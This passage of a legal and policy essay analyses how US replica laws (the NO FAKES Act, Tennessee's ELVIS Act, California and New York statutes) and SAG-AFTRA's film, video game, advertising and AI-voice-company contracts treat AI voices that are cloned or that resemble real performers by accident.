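The potential damages create an incentive to remove unauthorised replicas. An individual who distributes one owes at least $5,000 per work, and a company owes at least $25,000. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply owes $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. A plaintiff can instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that total is higher, and punitive damages are available for wilful violations.

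The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. These exceptions do not apply to sexually explicit material. Labelling a voice as AI-generated is not a defence. This rule is sensible for deliberate clones, because a film company should not be able to replace an actor with a clone just by disclosing it.

### Where the federal bill stands

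The committee's vote in June was unanimous. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, however, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Senator Alex Padilla drew attention to the duties the bill places on platforms. Passing the bill quickly on the floor in September, without a recorded vote, would require every senator's agreement, so Cruz alone could prevent that. An ordinary vote would not require his agreement, but it would take time that Senate leaders may want for other bills.

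As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act. Unless it does so before the new Congress convenes in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. This may not change the bill's chances much, because the bill has sponsors from both parties. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship but will still be able to object.

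The Trump administration has separately tried to override state AI laws, raising the question of whether state replica laws will survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three measures, none of them a statute: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law alone, so it should not displace the right of publicity or the replica statutes.

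The NO FAKES Act is a greater threat to state law on voices. It would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act, California's two laws of 2024 and the *Midler* rule all existed by then. But if a California court extended *Midler* to accidental AI resemblances in 2027, a developer could argue that the extended claim came too late to be preserved. The plaintiff might reply that the court had only applied an old claim to new facts, or that an AI assistant's everyday speech is not an expressive work.

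### One accidental match under each law

The replica laws differ on how closely a voice must be tied to a person, what the defendant must know, and whether a tool can itself be unlawful.

| Law | Must the person be identifiable? | Must the defendant know? | Is a general-purpose speech model a prohibited tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes, readily | Yes, except that media carrying advertisements are liable if they should have known | No |
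| California's AB 2602 (contracts) | Yes, readily | Not relevant to whether a contract term is valid | No rule on tools |
| California's AB 1836 (the dead) | Yes, readily | The text does not require it | No rule on tools |
| New York's contract law | The replica must be hard to tell from the real person | Not relevant to whether a contract term is valid | No rule on tools |
| New York's disclosure law | No, the performer must not be recognisable | Yes, that the advertisement has a synthetic performer | No rule on tools |
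| NO FAKES Act (not enacted) | Yes, readily | Yes, or wilful avoidance; for platforms hosting uploads, a valid notice | No, unless the company markets it for cloning specific people |

Suppose a developer generates a voice at random and uses it in an assistant sold nationwide. The voice happens to sound exactly like a living audiobook narrator's. Thousands of her listeners recognise it, although few know her name. She has never dealt with the developer, and the model was not trained on her recordings. She writes to the company, enclosing statements from listeners, but it keeps using the voice.

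If a company puts an AI imitation of a woman's voice in a product, California's AB 2602 and New York's contract law do not protect her when she has no contract with the company. AB 1836 does not apply while she is alive. New York's disclosure law does not apply because the voice is in a product, not in a visual advertisement.

Tennessee's statute gives her a better chance than any other enacted law. It protects every individual, so she need not be famous, and it covers voices in products as well as advertisements. The company was not liable before her letter, because it did not know that the voice resembled hers. Afterwards, it knew that she objected and had never given permission. Her claim is serious, but no one can be confident that she would win. She would still have to persuade the court that a voice nobody copied from her is "attributable" to her, and that the company gained the necessary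 knowledge from listeners' statements.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a woman who is not publicly known might well lose a claim against a company whose AI voice resembles hers by coincidence, even after she writes to the company. If "public recognition" means that people know who she is, the company is exempt for as long as it uses the voice. The exemption would not apply if she were a film star, because a star is publicly recognised and her voice has commercial value. The company would have to withdraw the voice once it knew that it was an unauthorised replica of the star's.

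The exemption for a coincidental resemblance is defensible until the person whose voice it resembles complains. It is much less defensible afterwards, because the developer could generate another voice. A better clause would excuse the resemblance until the developer received convincing evidence of it, then allow a reasonable time to change the voice.

The ELVIS Act and the federal bill are both poorly suited to a conversational model that drifts into a user's voice. The model has just heard the user, so the resemblance isn't coincidental. But if only the user hears the imitation, the developer has hardly made the voice available to the public, which the ELVIS Act's broadest claim and the federal bill both require. A few seconds of imitation might also count as fleeting under the bill's exceptions. The user would have a stronger case if the conversation were broadcast or other people were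 on the call.

### Would platforms remove too much?

Critics expect platforms to remove lawful material because leaving it up risks large damages and taking it down risks very little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's charge that the bill would add a layer of censorship rests mainly on this incentive. Platform staff can't easily tell a cloned voice from that of a real person who sounds similar, and they can't tell from a recording whether the person imitated gave permission.

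The bill's supporters can cite several protections. Representative María Salazar's office presents the counter-notice process, new in this version, as a safeguard for free speech. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies is treated as having known the notice was false. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed the material was not a replica owes only actual damages.

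These protections are weaker in practice than they look. To send a counter-notice, the uploader must sign it in front of a notary, swear to its contents under penalty of perjury and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. An amateur comedian may well decide that a short video isn't worth the trouble. Even after a proper counter-notice, the platform may decline to restore the material. Congress could fix much of this by dropping the notary requirement and making platforms restore material when nobody sues.

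The fear that the bill would require filters for similar voices is less well founded. The bill defines a digital fingerprint as one that is almost certain not to match different material, so platforms have to find further copies of the same file but not other recordings that sound like it. If a mistaken notice took down one recording by an actress who resembles a star, the platform would not have to remove her others. The bill doesn't forbid voice filters, however, and a cautious platform might still install one.

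### Parody

A parody usually needs a recognisable voice, so it looks like the imitations these laws prohibit. The federal bill exempts parody and satire, but only where the use is consistent with the public interest in "bona fide" commentary or humour. A politician's lawyer could argue that a cruel imitation is not bona fide. Tennessee's exceptions apply only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects the use, so they may add little to a defendant's existing constitutional defence.

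Supporters can reply that courts have separated parody from exploitation for decades, and that a written exception gives a comedian something clear to cite. That is a good answer once a case reaches a judge, but it does little to help a comedian whose satire is taken down in the last week of an election campaign. The satire would stay offline for at least two weeks even if the comedian responded immediately and the platform agreed. Weighing several factors, as the Copyright Office prefers, would not solve this problem either, because platforms would find a balancing test even harder to apply than a list of exceptions.

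### Licences that sign the right away

If a law gives performers a right over replicas, companies can ask them to sign that right over. A young singer might accept a broad licence to get a first record contract and find, years later, that the label can release songs in her voice without her. Jennifer Rothman's criticism of laws that let labels control artists' voices applies here too.

The federal bill bars living people from permanently transferring the right, even through bankruptcy. Licences must be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. A licence for someone under 18 can last at most five years, needs court approval, and ends when the person turns 18. California's and New York's contract laws set no time limit, but they cover both existing and future work contracts in states where much of the entertainment industry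 hires. The federal limits would apply only to licences signed after enactment.

Ten years is still a long time in a singer's career, and after the licence expires a company may keep using replicas already in a recording or film, as the licence's terms allow. This is reasonable for a finished film, since a studio could hardly withdraw it every ten years. It is less reassuring for a narrator whose licence let a publisher generate hundreds of audiobooks, because those books could compete with her new work indefinitely. She could refuse to grant more licences only if she could afford to.

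The bill's limits on how long a licence can last and how vague its terms can be do not apply to licences governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas. The exemption is based on the assumption that a union can negotiate better protection than Congress would impose. For performers covered by such an agreement, the union's contract would determine how long a company can use a replica and how precisely it must describe the use.

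## The argument for union contracts: film and television

SAG-AFTRA argues that a union contract can settle consent and pay before anyone makes a replica. Bette Midler could sue Ford only after its commercial imitating her voice had aired. Under the union's film and television agreement, an actress knows from the start that the studio needs her signature before it copies her voice. If the studio breaks the rules, the dispute goes to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome both sides have agreed in advance to accept.

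The current agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 and builds on categories that the union and the studios agreed on in 2023. Its rules are strong against copying that a studio plans but much weaker against accidental resemblance, because the definitions depend heavily on what the studio intended.

### Copies of a performer the studio has hired

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) has one set of rules for performers who work on a film and another for people who don't. If an actress has a job on the film and takes part in making a digital copy of herself, for example by sitting for a scan, the copy is an "Employment-Based Digital Replica", provided it is made to portray her in pictures or sound she never recorded. A copy of her voice alone is enough.

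The studio must give the performer 48 hours' notice of the session, or tell her when it hires her if that is later, and she must consent in a statement that she signs or initials separately. The session counts as working time. If she has no other work on the film that day, she generally earns a day's pay, or half a day's pay if the studio arranged a session of up to four hours to suit her schedule.

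Using the replica in new material also requires consent, with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The performer earns what she would have earned in person. If a studio hires her for one day and then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more, it owes her four more days at her usual daily rate, plus residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or programme reaches further markets. The studio makes its own good-faith estimate of how many days the scenes would have taken. It owes nothing extra if her salary would have covered those days anyway, or if it only changes a scene she did perform. The agreement's example of such a change is moving an actor from the front seat of a car to the back.

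A studio that wants to use the replica in a different film must get her consent again and negotiate a separate fee. It can't normally get this consent when it first hires her, which is when she is least able to refuse. The exception is a group of projects, such as a trilogy, that the studio identifies and describes at the outset. These rules are much stricter than the NO FAKES Act, under which a performer without a union contract could sign a single licence lasting ten years.

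Consent for the film she is working on is less secure. The studio can put the request in her employment contract, and the AI terms do not stop it from hiring someone else if she refuses. A star can negotiate over this, but an actress who needs the job will probably sign.

The agreement deals separately with digital alteration, meaning changes to a performance an actress did record. The studio again needs her consent and must describe the change, unless the performance stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It doesn't need her consent for routine editing, such as noise reduction and changes to timing, pitch or tone. An editor could therefore lower her pitch without asking her and happen to bring her voice close to a star's. The star would have no say under the alteration rules, which protect only the person whose performance the studio changed.

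### Copies of someone the studio never hired

A studio can also build a replica from old films, interviews or audiobooks without meeting the performer. Under the agreement, such a replica is an "Independently Created Digital Replica" if its voice or likeness is recognisable as an identifiable performer's, it plays a character rather than the performer, and the performer has no contract to play that role.

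The studio needs the performer's written consent, with a reasonably specific description, before it releases the material, and it must negotiate a fee. The 2023 agreement set no minimum fee but required contributions to the performer's pension and health plans. Consent is unnecessary where the First Amendment protects the use, as it may for satire or a biographical film.

Consent for both kinds of replica continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without giving consent, the studio must get it from whoever holds the rights, or from the union if nobody can find that person.

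The rules on independently created replicas matter most to the victim of a sound-alike, because they can help a performer who has no connection with the production. But the definition covers only an asset that is "intended to create, and does create, the clear impression" of a recognisable performer.

### Synthetic performers and the facial-feature clause

Some AI performers are not copies of anyone in particular. Under the 2023 agreement, a digital creation is a "Synthetic Performer" if it meets four conditions: it looks, as the studio intended, like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one; no human provides its voice; it is not a digital replica; and no human performer has a contract to play the part.

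A synthetic performer cannot be asked for consent, so the studio deals with the union instead. If the studio uses one in a human role that it would otherwise have given to a union performer, it must notify the union and offer to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" mean that the union could bargain and get nothing. The rule does not cover dragons, talking animals or other non-human characters, which studios have long made by computer.

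Another clause applies when a synthetic performer has one recognisable feature, such as a well-known actor's eyes on an otherwise unfamiliar face. The studio must negotiate directly with that actor and get their consent, but it then does not have to bargain with the union over that synthetic performer.

The clause applies only if the studio intended to create an actor's recognisable facial feature and did so by putting both the actor's name and the feature into the prompt, the instructions it gives the AI system. A contract bulletin from SAG-AFTRA to its members includes the same condition. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023) summarised the clause more broadly, as though any recognisable feature would trigger it. The clause does not apply if a model gives a character a star's eyes because it was trained on thousands of pictures of the star. Read literally, it also does not apply if the studio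 uploads the star's photograph without a name. An arbitrator might accept a nickname or an unmistakable description as a name, but could hardly apply the clause to a prompt that referred to nobody.

The clause covers only principal facial features, which it lists as eyes, nose, mouth and ears, so it does not protect voices. This matters less when a studio deliberately copies a whole voice, because the result is an independently created replica and the studio needs consent anyway. But a single vocal feature does not have the protection that the clause gives a star's eyes. A studio that asked for one actor's laugh in an otherwise unfamiliar voice would need that actor's consent only if the laugh made the character as a whole recognisable.

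### Tilly Norwood and the 2026 agreement

In 2025, the company Particle 6 introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that it promotes as an actress. According to the character's website, it has a music video and a feature film in development. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* (2026) reports the union's objection that the character has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion". In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, the character's creator defended it as a source of work for people in the industry.

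The controversy raised a problem that consent could not solve, because a studio that casts an invented performer may replace an actor without copying anyone. Before the 2026 negotiations, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose what people in Hollywood called the "Tilly Tax". Under it, a studio using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources called the idea a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

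The two sides instead agreed on a test. The studios declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which draws on the union's 18-page summary, explains that the synthetic performer is compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. A studio that wants a synthetic performer for a stunt that would kill a human must therefore also explain why it could not use a replica of a consenting, paid actor.

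That second comparison is the strongest part of the test. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers differ little in what they can do. If so, a studio will seldom be able to show that it needs the synthetic one. The comparison may also reduce accidental imitation, though that isn't its purpose. A studio that uses a replica knows whose voice it is and has that person's consent. The actor could still happen to sound like someone else, as in the dispute over Sky, but the studio could show where the voice came from.

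The studio must first notify the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which a studio would have to build into its shooting schedule. The union can seek damages beyond what a human would have earned in the role. This is important for small parts, where a studio might otherwise ignore the rule and accept paying a day's wages in damages.

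The agreement's weakness is that it does not define "significant additional value". A studio could argue that a cheaper synthetic performer adds value by leaving more money for the rest of the film. The union would answer that the value must be to the film itself. The union's reading seems better, since almost any synthetic performer would qualify if savings counted, but the phrase does not rule out the studio's. The studios also stated only what they "do not intend" to do, which is odd wording for a binding promise, though the right to arbitrate violations suggests that both sides meant it to be binding.

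The 2026 agreement also closed several gaps in the rules on replicas.

| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a hired performer made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Doubtful, because the definition required physical participation | Same protections as a replica made with a scan |
| Altering a performance without consent if it stays "as scripted" | No definition of "scripted" | Only a script that the performer had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
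| Fee for an independently created replica | Open to negotiation, with no minimum | At least the day performer's rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub a performance into another language | The studio did not need consent | Consent required for productions that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Using replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Forbidden where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
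| Transferring a replica to another company | No specific rule | The studio stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the rules |

The change on scans matters most for voices, because a studio can clone an actor's voice from dialogue it already has. Under the 2023 wording, a studio could argue that such a clone was not an employment-based replica, because the actor had not helped make it. If the actor had a contract for the role, the clone was not an independently created replica either. The union calls the new rule a clarification, but the rule removes a serious argument that studios could have made.

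Before asking to scan someone, studios must now also have a business reason they can state, though they don't have to volunteer it. They must restrict access to replicas and make commercially reasonable efforts to protect them from unauthorised use and copying. These duties should reduce the risk that a voice ends up in products its owner never approved.

The rules on training data are weaker. In 2023 the studios promised only to meet regularly with the union to discuss what payment, if any, performers should receive when studios train AI on their work to create synthetic performers. Under the 2026 agreement, a studio must notify the union in writing if it is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial AI system open to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including pay. A speech model trained on the licensed performances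 could memorise an actor's voice, but neither the actor nor the union can veto the licence. A studio does not have to notify the union when it trains its own model.

### The vote and the critics

Members ratified the agreement in a vote that closed on June 4, 2026. *No more strikes?*, from RedShark News, gives the result as 91.4 percent in favour on a turnout of 19.3 percent, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted yes. In 2023, according to SAG-AFTRA, 78.3 percent voted in favour on a turnout of 38.2 percent, so about 30 percent of eligible members voted yes. The lower turnout may not mean much, because the 2023 vote followed a long strike, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) describes the 2026 negotiations as free of drama and ratification as widely expected.

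Some members think the "significant additional value" test is too vague to hold up and expect studios to probe its limits. Welk reports in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that others see anything short of a ban on synthetic performers as a failure. Critics also object to the contract's length. It lasts four years instead of the usual three, so the union can't strike over AI until 2030, however fast the technology changes.

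Crabtree-Ireland responds to the charge of vagueness by saying that studios don't know how an arbitrator will read the test either, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". He conceded in Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* that the agreement doesn't completely prohibit synthetic performers, but said it allows them only in "unusual circumstances". *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), in SAG-AFTRA's magazine, explains that the studios asked for the contract's fourth year to gain stability, and that the union agreed only once they had made it worthwhile for members.

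The reply on vagueness is reasonable for now. A studio with a release date has good reason to avoid a month of bargaining followed by a claim for damages of unknown size. But the deterrent depends on uncertainty about how arbitrators will rule. If the first decision counts savings as value, studios will know they can use synthetic performers quite freely, and the union will have to wait until 2030 to strike for better terms. A decision the other way would give members much of what they wanted from a ban.

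The length of the contract is harder to defend. In less than three years, the studios and the union had to correct the 2023 agreement's rules on scans, scripts and dubbing in its successor. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the new process lets the two sides keep discussing AI on real projects as its use develops. That should help with individual cases, but the studios don't have to change the contract before it expires. SAG-AFTRA negotiates other kinds of work separately, and *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that a television animation deal with expanded AI terms went to members in October.

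### A generated voice that viewers recognise

Suppose a studio bound by the 2026 agreement needs a hotel clerk for one scene. It generates the clerk's face and voice with an AI system, asking only for a tired, middle-aged man. Viewers recognise the voice as that of a union member who has played supporting parts for twenty years. He did not work on the film, and the studio's records show that nobody used his name or his recordings.

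The facial-feature clause doesn't help the performer, because it doesn't cover voices or features that nobody requested in a prompt. The clerk also isn't an employment-based replica, since the studio never employed the performer. That leaves the rules on independently created replicas and on synthetic performers.

The member would prefer the clerk to count as an independently created replica, because he would then have had a right to refuse and to be paid. He could argue that the studio intended viewers to take the clerk for a human performer, and that the voice is recognisable as his. The studio would reply that the clerk counts as a replica only if the studio also intended viewers to recognise a particular person. The studio's reading is more natural, and the union's own contract bulletin supports it by describing a replica as a character that someone "created to resemble an actual performer".

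But the clerk may not be a synthetic performer either, because a synthetic performer must not be recognisable as any identifiable performer, and viewers have recognised this one. The definition of a replica depends on what the studio intended, while the definition of a synthetic performer also depends on the result, so an accidental match can fall outside both. Read literally, the agreement would leave the studio better off than if its invented clerk had not sounded like a real actor.

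An arbitrator would probably try to avoid that result. The union's best claim is under the synthetic performer rules, and it has a good argument based on timing. The studio set out to make a synthetic performer and put it in a human role, so it should have notified the union and justified its choice before release, when nobody had yet recognised the voice. If it did neither, it can hardly plead that it accidentally made something else.

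The union would normally bring the grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, and the 2026 summary expressly gives it the right to arbitrate over synthetic performers. The union could seek more than the day's pay a human clerk would have earned. But the claim would be for a lost job, not a copied voice, and the summary has no provision for paying the member any of the money. If the studio had followed the procedure and the union had accepted the synthetic clerk, there would be no violation, and the member would probably get nothing under the contract.

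If the arbitrator accepted the member's argument instead, the member could claim the fee he should have been able to negotiate. The contract now guarantees at least the day performer's rate, plus residuals if a human playing the part would have earned them. For one short scene, that is not much money, and far less than Tom Waits won in court.

The member could not use arbitration to get the voice out of the film under either set of rules. The 2023 agreement limits remedies for replicas and synthetic performers to money, and the 2026 changes concern how much the union can claim rather than what an arbitrator can order. He would have to sue under the right of publicity to stop the use, and would face the problems of fame and intent that any accidental match raises.

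The actor has a stronger case if the studio brings the clerk back in a sequel. By then the studio knows that viewers hear him in the voice, and if it keeps the voice anyway, an arbitrator could fairly find that it intends the resemblance. The studio would then need his written consent and would have to pay him, so it would more likely generate a different voice.

The two sides could fix most of this without rewriting the agreement. The studio already has to notify the union before it uses a synthetic performer. The union could ask to hear the voice then and play it to casting directors and members, who would be more likely than an ordinary listening panel to recognise a working actor whom the public knows only by voice. The definition of a replica could also cover any voice that the studio keeps using after receiving good evidence that people recognise it as a performer's, whatever the studio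 intended.

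## Union contracts for games, advertising, recordings and AI voice companies

In video games, radio advertisements and audiobooks, unlike in films, the voice is most or all of the performance, so a speech model can do nearly everything the producer pays the performer for. SAG-AFTRA's contracts for these kinds of work differ on some basic questions, including whether listeners must recognise the performer in an AI voice before the performer has any rights over it.

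### The video game agreement

The union struck against the major game companies on July 26, 2024, mainly over AI, and suspended the strike in June 2025. In July 2025, 95% of the members who voted approved a new Interactive Media Agreement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The agreement binds companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney until October 31, 2028.

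The agreement's main category covers replicas made primarily from work the performer did under the game contract. According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a replica belongs in this category only if the studio uses it to generate new performances in the performer's place and the result is "objectively identifiable" as that performer. A second category covers replicas made from other recordings, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into an AI generator. For these replicas, the agreement protects only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, and it sets no minimum fee except for live speech. In both categories the studio needs written consent, on much the same terms as in film.

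### Whether anyone must recognise the performer

In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA had proposed a different test, which would have covered any voice that was either readily identifiable as a performer's or traceable to the performer through contracts and other business records. The union explained, "We mostly perform characters that are not identifiable as us." An actor who growls as a troll for three days, for example, may be unrecognisable even to friends. The union also worried that a voice blended from several actors might not count as anyone's replica because, by its account, the employers had confirmed that a replica meant one performer and one character.

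The employers held out, and by May the union had conceded on recognisability, as it acknowledged in SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). Davis+Gilbert conclude that a generated performance that nobody could objectively identify appears to be exempt, and that studios and the union may end up arguing over what counts as objectively identifiable, because the phrase is undefined.

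This was a real loss for performers whose recordings go into unrecognisable characters, but it matters much less to someone whom an AI voice resembles by accident. The union's records test would not have helped her, because no record would link the voice to her. The agreement's test is based on how the voice sounds, which could help her, but it applies only if the studio built the voice primarily from her performances or used her name in a prompt. A general speech model that memorised her voice along with thousands of others meets neither condition, even if many players recognise her.

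The union also complained in May that the employers' wording did not protect actors when a studio prompted a system with a character's name instead of the actor's. The final agreement, as Davis+Gilbert describe it, still refers only to the performer's name. For replicas outside these categories, the employers promised only that studios would obey the law in their May 9 offer, which SAG-AFTRA posted as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), leaving performers to rely on the right of publicity.

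### Pay by the line, and for characters that talk back

A studio that generates dialogue in advance from a replica in the main category pays one session fee for every 300 lines, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). A line averages ten words, and a single roar or grunt also counts as a line. According to the union's March account of the terms, a partial block of 300 counts as a full one, so 1,000 lines would cost four session fees.

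Some characters instead talk with players in speech that a model generates during the game. Nobody can count those lines in advance, so the agreement sets a minimum payment of 7.5 times scale, the union's basic rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. That minimum would pay for about 2,250 lines at the ordinary rate. A popular character could easily say a million lines, which would cost more than 3,300 session fees if paid by the line.

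In March the union had asked for at least five times scale for each year of use and for consent to lapse after five years. The employers' May offer had a single minimum payment per game. If the final text kept that structure, the performer earns more than under the union's March proposal only when the character is in use for a year or less. Consent also protects the performer less here, because the performer must be told beforehand that the studio plans live speech but can't know what the character will say.

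Studios must send performers a report within 90 days of a game's release. The report lists the characters for which the studio used a replica and shows how the pay was calculated, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. This should expose underpayment, but it is less likely to expose a disputed replica, because the studio writes the report and has no reason to list a voice it thinks is not identifiable as anyone's.

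A strike suspends consent to generate new material, so a studio can't use a striking actor's replica to finish a game. But Slator reports that a performer can't withdraw a replica once the studio has built it into a game to generate live speech. A character could therefore keep speaking new lines in an actor's voice during a strike.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games gave its online game Fortnite a Darth Vader character who could talk with players. An AI model imitated the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Jones had signed a deal with the voice company Respeecher that allowed such uses of his archived recordings, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. His family supported the project.

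SAG-AFTRA complained on behalf of human actors who, it said, had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games. It said Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced such work with AI without notifying the union or bargaining. On May 19 the union filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) points out that the dispute was more about process than technology. The union alleged that Llama had changed the terms of employment on its own.

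In *Midler* and *Waits*, a sound-alike did work that the star had refused. Here, the sound-alikes had been doing legitimate work and lost it to a licensed copy of the star's voice. The right of publicity doesn't protect them, because nobody imitated their voices.

The charge apparently ended without a ruling on whether a company must bargain before replacing human voice-matchers with a replica. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by July 31, about three weeks after members approved the game agreement. The report relied on posts on X, and neither side had confirmed the withdrawal.

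The new agreement probably wouldn't have saved their jobs either. Its replica terms protect the performer whose voice the studio copies, and a studio doesn't need to get that performer's consent itself if it gets the replica from a company the performer has authorised. Carcasole reports that in April 2026 Epic began letting people who build games inside Fortnite add talking AI characters, with technology from companies including ElevenLabs. Many of those builders have presumably never dealt with a union.

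### The advertising contracts

Advertisers and their agencies accepted broader terms in 2025 without a strike. The Commercials Contracts, one for filmed advertisements and one for audio, took effect that April and last three years. Of those voting, 96.9% approved them.

SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary of the contracts defines a digital replica as a computer program, made "in whole or in part" from a performer's voice, image or performance, that can independently generate new performances. The definition does not require anyone to recognise the result, so a voice blended from four actors is a replica of all four. Read literally, the definition also covers a general speech model with one union actor in its training data, which would make using the model in advertising almost unworkable. An arbitrator would probably look for a closer connection, but if a model memorised an actress's voice and reproduced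 it in a commercial, she would have an argument under this definition that she lacks under the game agreement.

Consent for commercials works much as it does in film, with one addition. If the producer needs the performer's services to make the replica and first asks on the day of the job, the performer can refuse in good faith. The producer may then end the job but still owes that day's pay. When a commercial uses the replica, the performer normally gets at least 1.5 session fees, plus the fees that performers earn when advertisers hold or run a commercial. The producer must delete the replica within 90 days after permission to keep it expires and certify in writing that it has done so.

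Producers also may not train generative AI on work done under the contracts, or authorise anyone else to do so, without the union's consent. The film studios have agreed only to notify and discuss. The ban can't stop an outside developer from copying broadcast commercials without permission.

| Question | Video games | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Must the performer be identifiable in the result? | Yes, "objectively" | Not under the definition |
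| How much of the replica must come from the performer? | Most of it, unless someone used the performer's name as a prompt | Any part |
| Minimum pay | A session fee per 300 lines for replicas from game work; 7.5 times scale for live speech | Normally 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus holding and use fees |
| What happens during a strike? | New material stops, but live speech already in a game can continue | Consent to new performances lapses |

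The contracts also include terms meant to make synthetic performers as expensive as people. A producer may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money. A producer that breaks this rule must pay the union's benefit plans whatever a human would have earned in the role. If the commercial also has a union performer on camera, even a producer with an acceptable reason must pay the benefit funds 1.5 session fees, contributions on those fees, and any applicable holding and use fees. These payments resemble the "Tilly Tax" that the film agreement left out.

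If no union performer appears on camera, the producer only has to bargain in good faith over the amount. This significantly weakens the AI terms for voice work, because they also apply to audio commercials, which never have anyone on camera. Read literally, the terms would never require a producer of a radio advertisement to pay the fixed charge.

A producer who makes a synthetic performer by prompting a system with an identified performer's name, photograph or recording needs that person's consent and must pay at least a session fee. Unlike the film agreement's facial-feature clause, this rule protects voices. However, the performer gets nothing under these terms if a system produces a recognisable voice without a prompt that identifies them and nobody can show that their recordings went into the system.

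### Animation, recordings and audiobooks

The television animation agreement that preceded the October 2026 deal already covered replicas that producers could attribute to a performer through business records, according to the union's March 2025 comparison. The union failed to win this test in games. The test suits animation, where one actor may voice several very different characters.

Since 2024, the union's Sound Recordings Code with the major labels has required a label to get an artist's consent and pay the artist before releasing a recording that uses a replica of the artist's voice. The code also reserves the terms "artist" and "singer" for humans. The consent rule partly addresses the concern that labels will control their artists' voices. It would not have helped Debra Laws, because Sony sampled her real recording rather than using a replica of her voice.

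Audiobook terms vary by publisher. In the best-known AI dispute, narrators discovered in 2023 that Findaway Voices, a distributor owned by Spotify, had a contract clause that let Apple use their recordings for machine learning. SAG-AFTRA objected, and the companies agreed to stop using its members' recordings in this way, but the agreement didn't cover other narrators.

### Agreements with AI voice companies

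These contracts bind companies that use voices. The union has also signed agreements with companies that make AI voices, which are closer to the source of an unintended imitation. It announced the first in January 2024, with Replica Studios, which supplied AI voices to game developers. *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), by the voice actors' association NAVA, lists only this agreement and the film agreement as having AI terms at that point. The games and television animation contracts were still in negotiation.

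GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* reports that many prominent voice actors were angry and said the deal had blindsided them. The union had announced that "affected members" approved it, then explained that its negotiating committee for games had done the bargaining and that the contract did not require a vote. The union then published the full text, including its terms on consent and pay. Members could reasonably object to learning about the deal afterwards, but without it, actors would have had to negotiate with AI voice companies alone.

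The union signed two more agreements in 2024, with Narrativ and Ethovox. Narrativ runs a marketplace where members can license replicas of their voices for audio advertisements, at or above the union's minimum rate. Ethovox set out to build a general voice model from recordings of actors who agreed to take part and would share in the revenue.

The Ethovox approach could do the most to prevent accidental imitation, because the developer knows every speaker in its training data and can check new voices against all of them.

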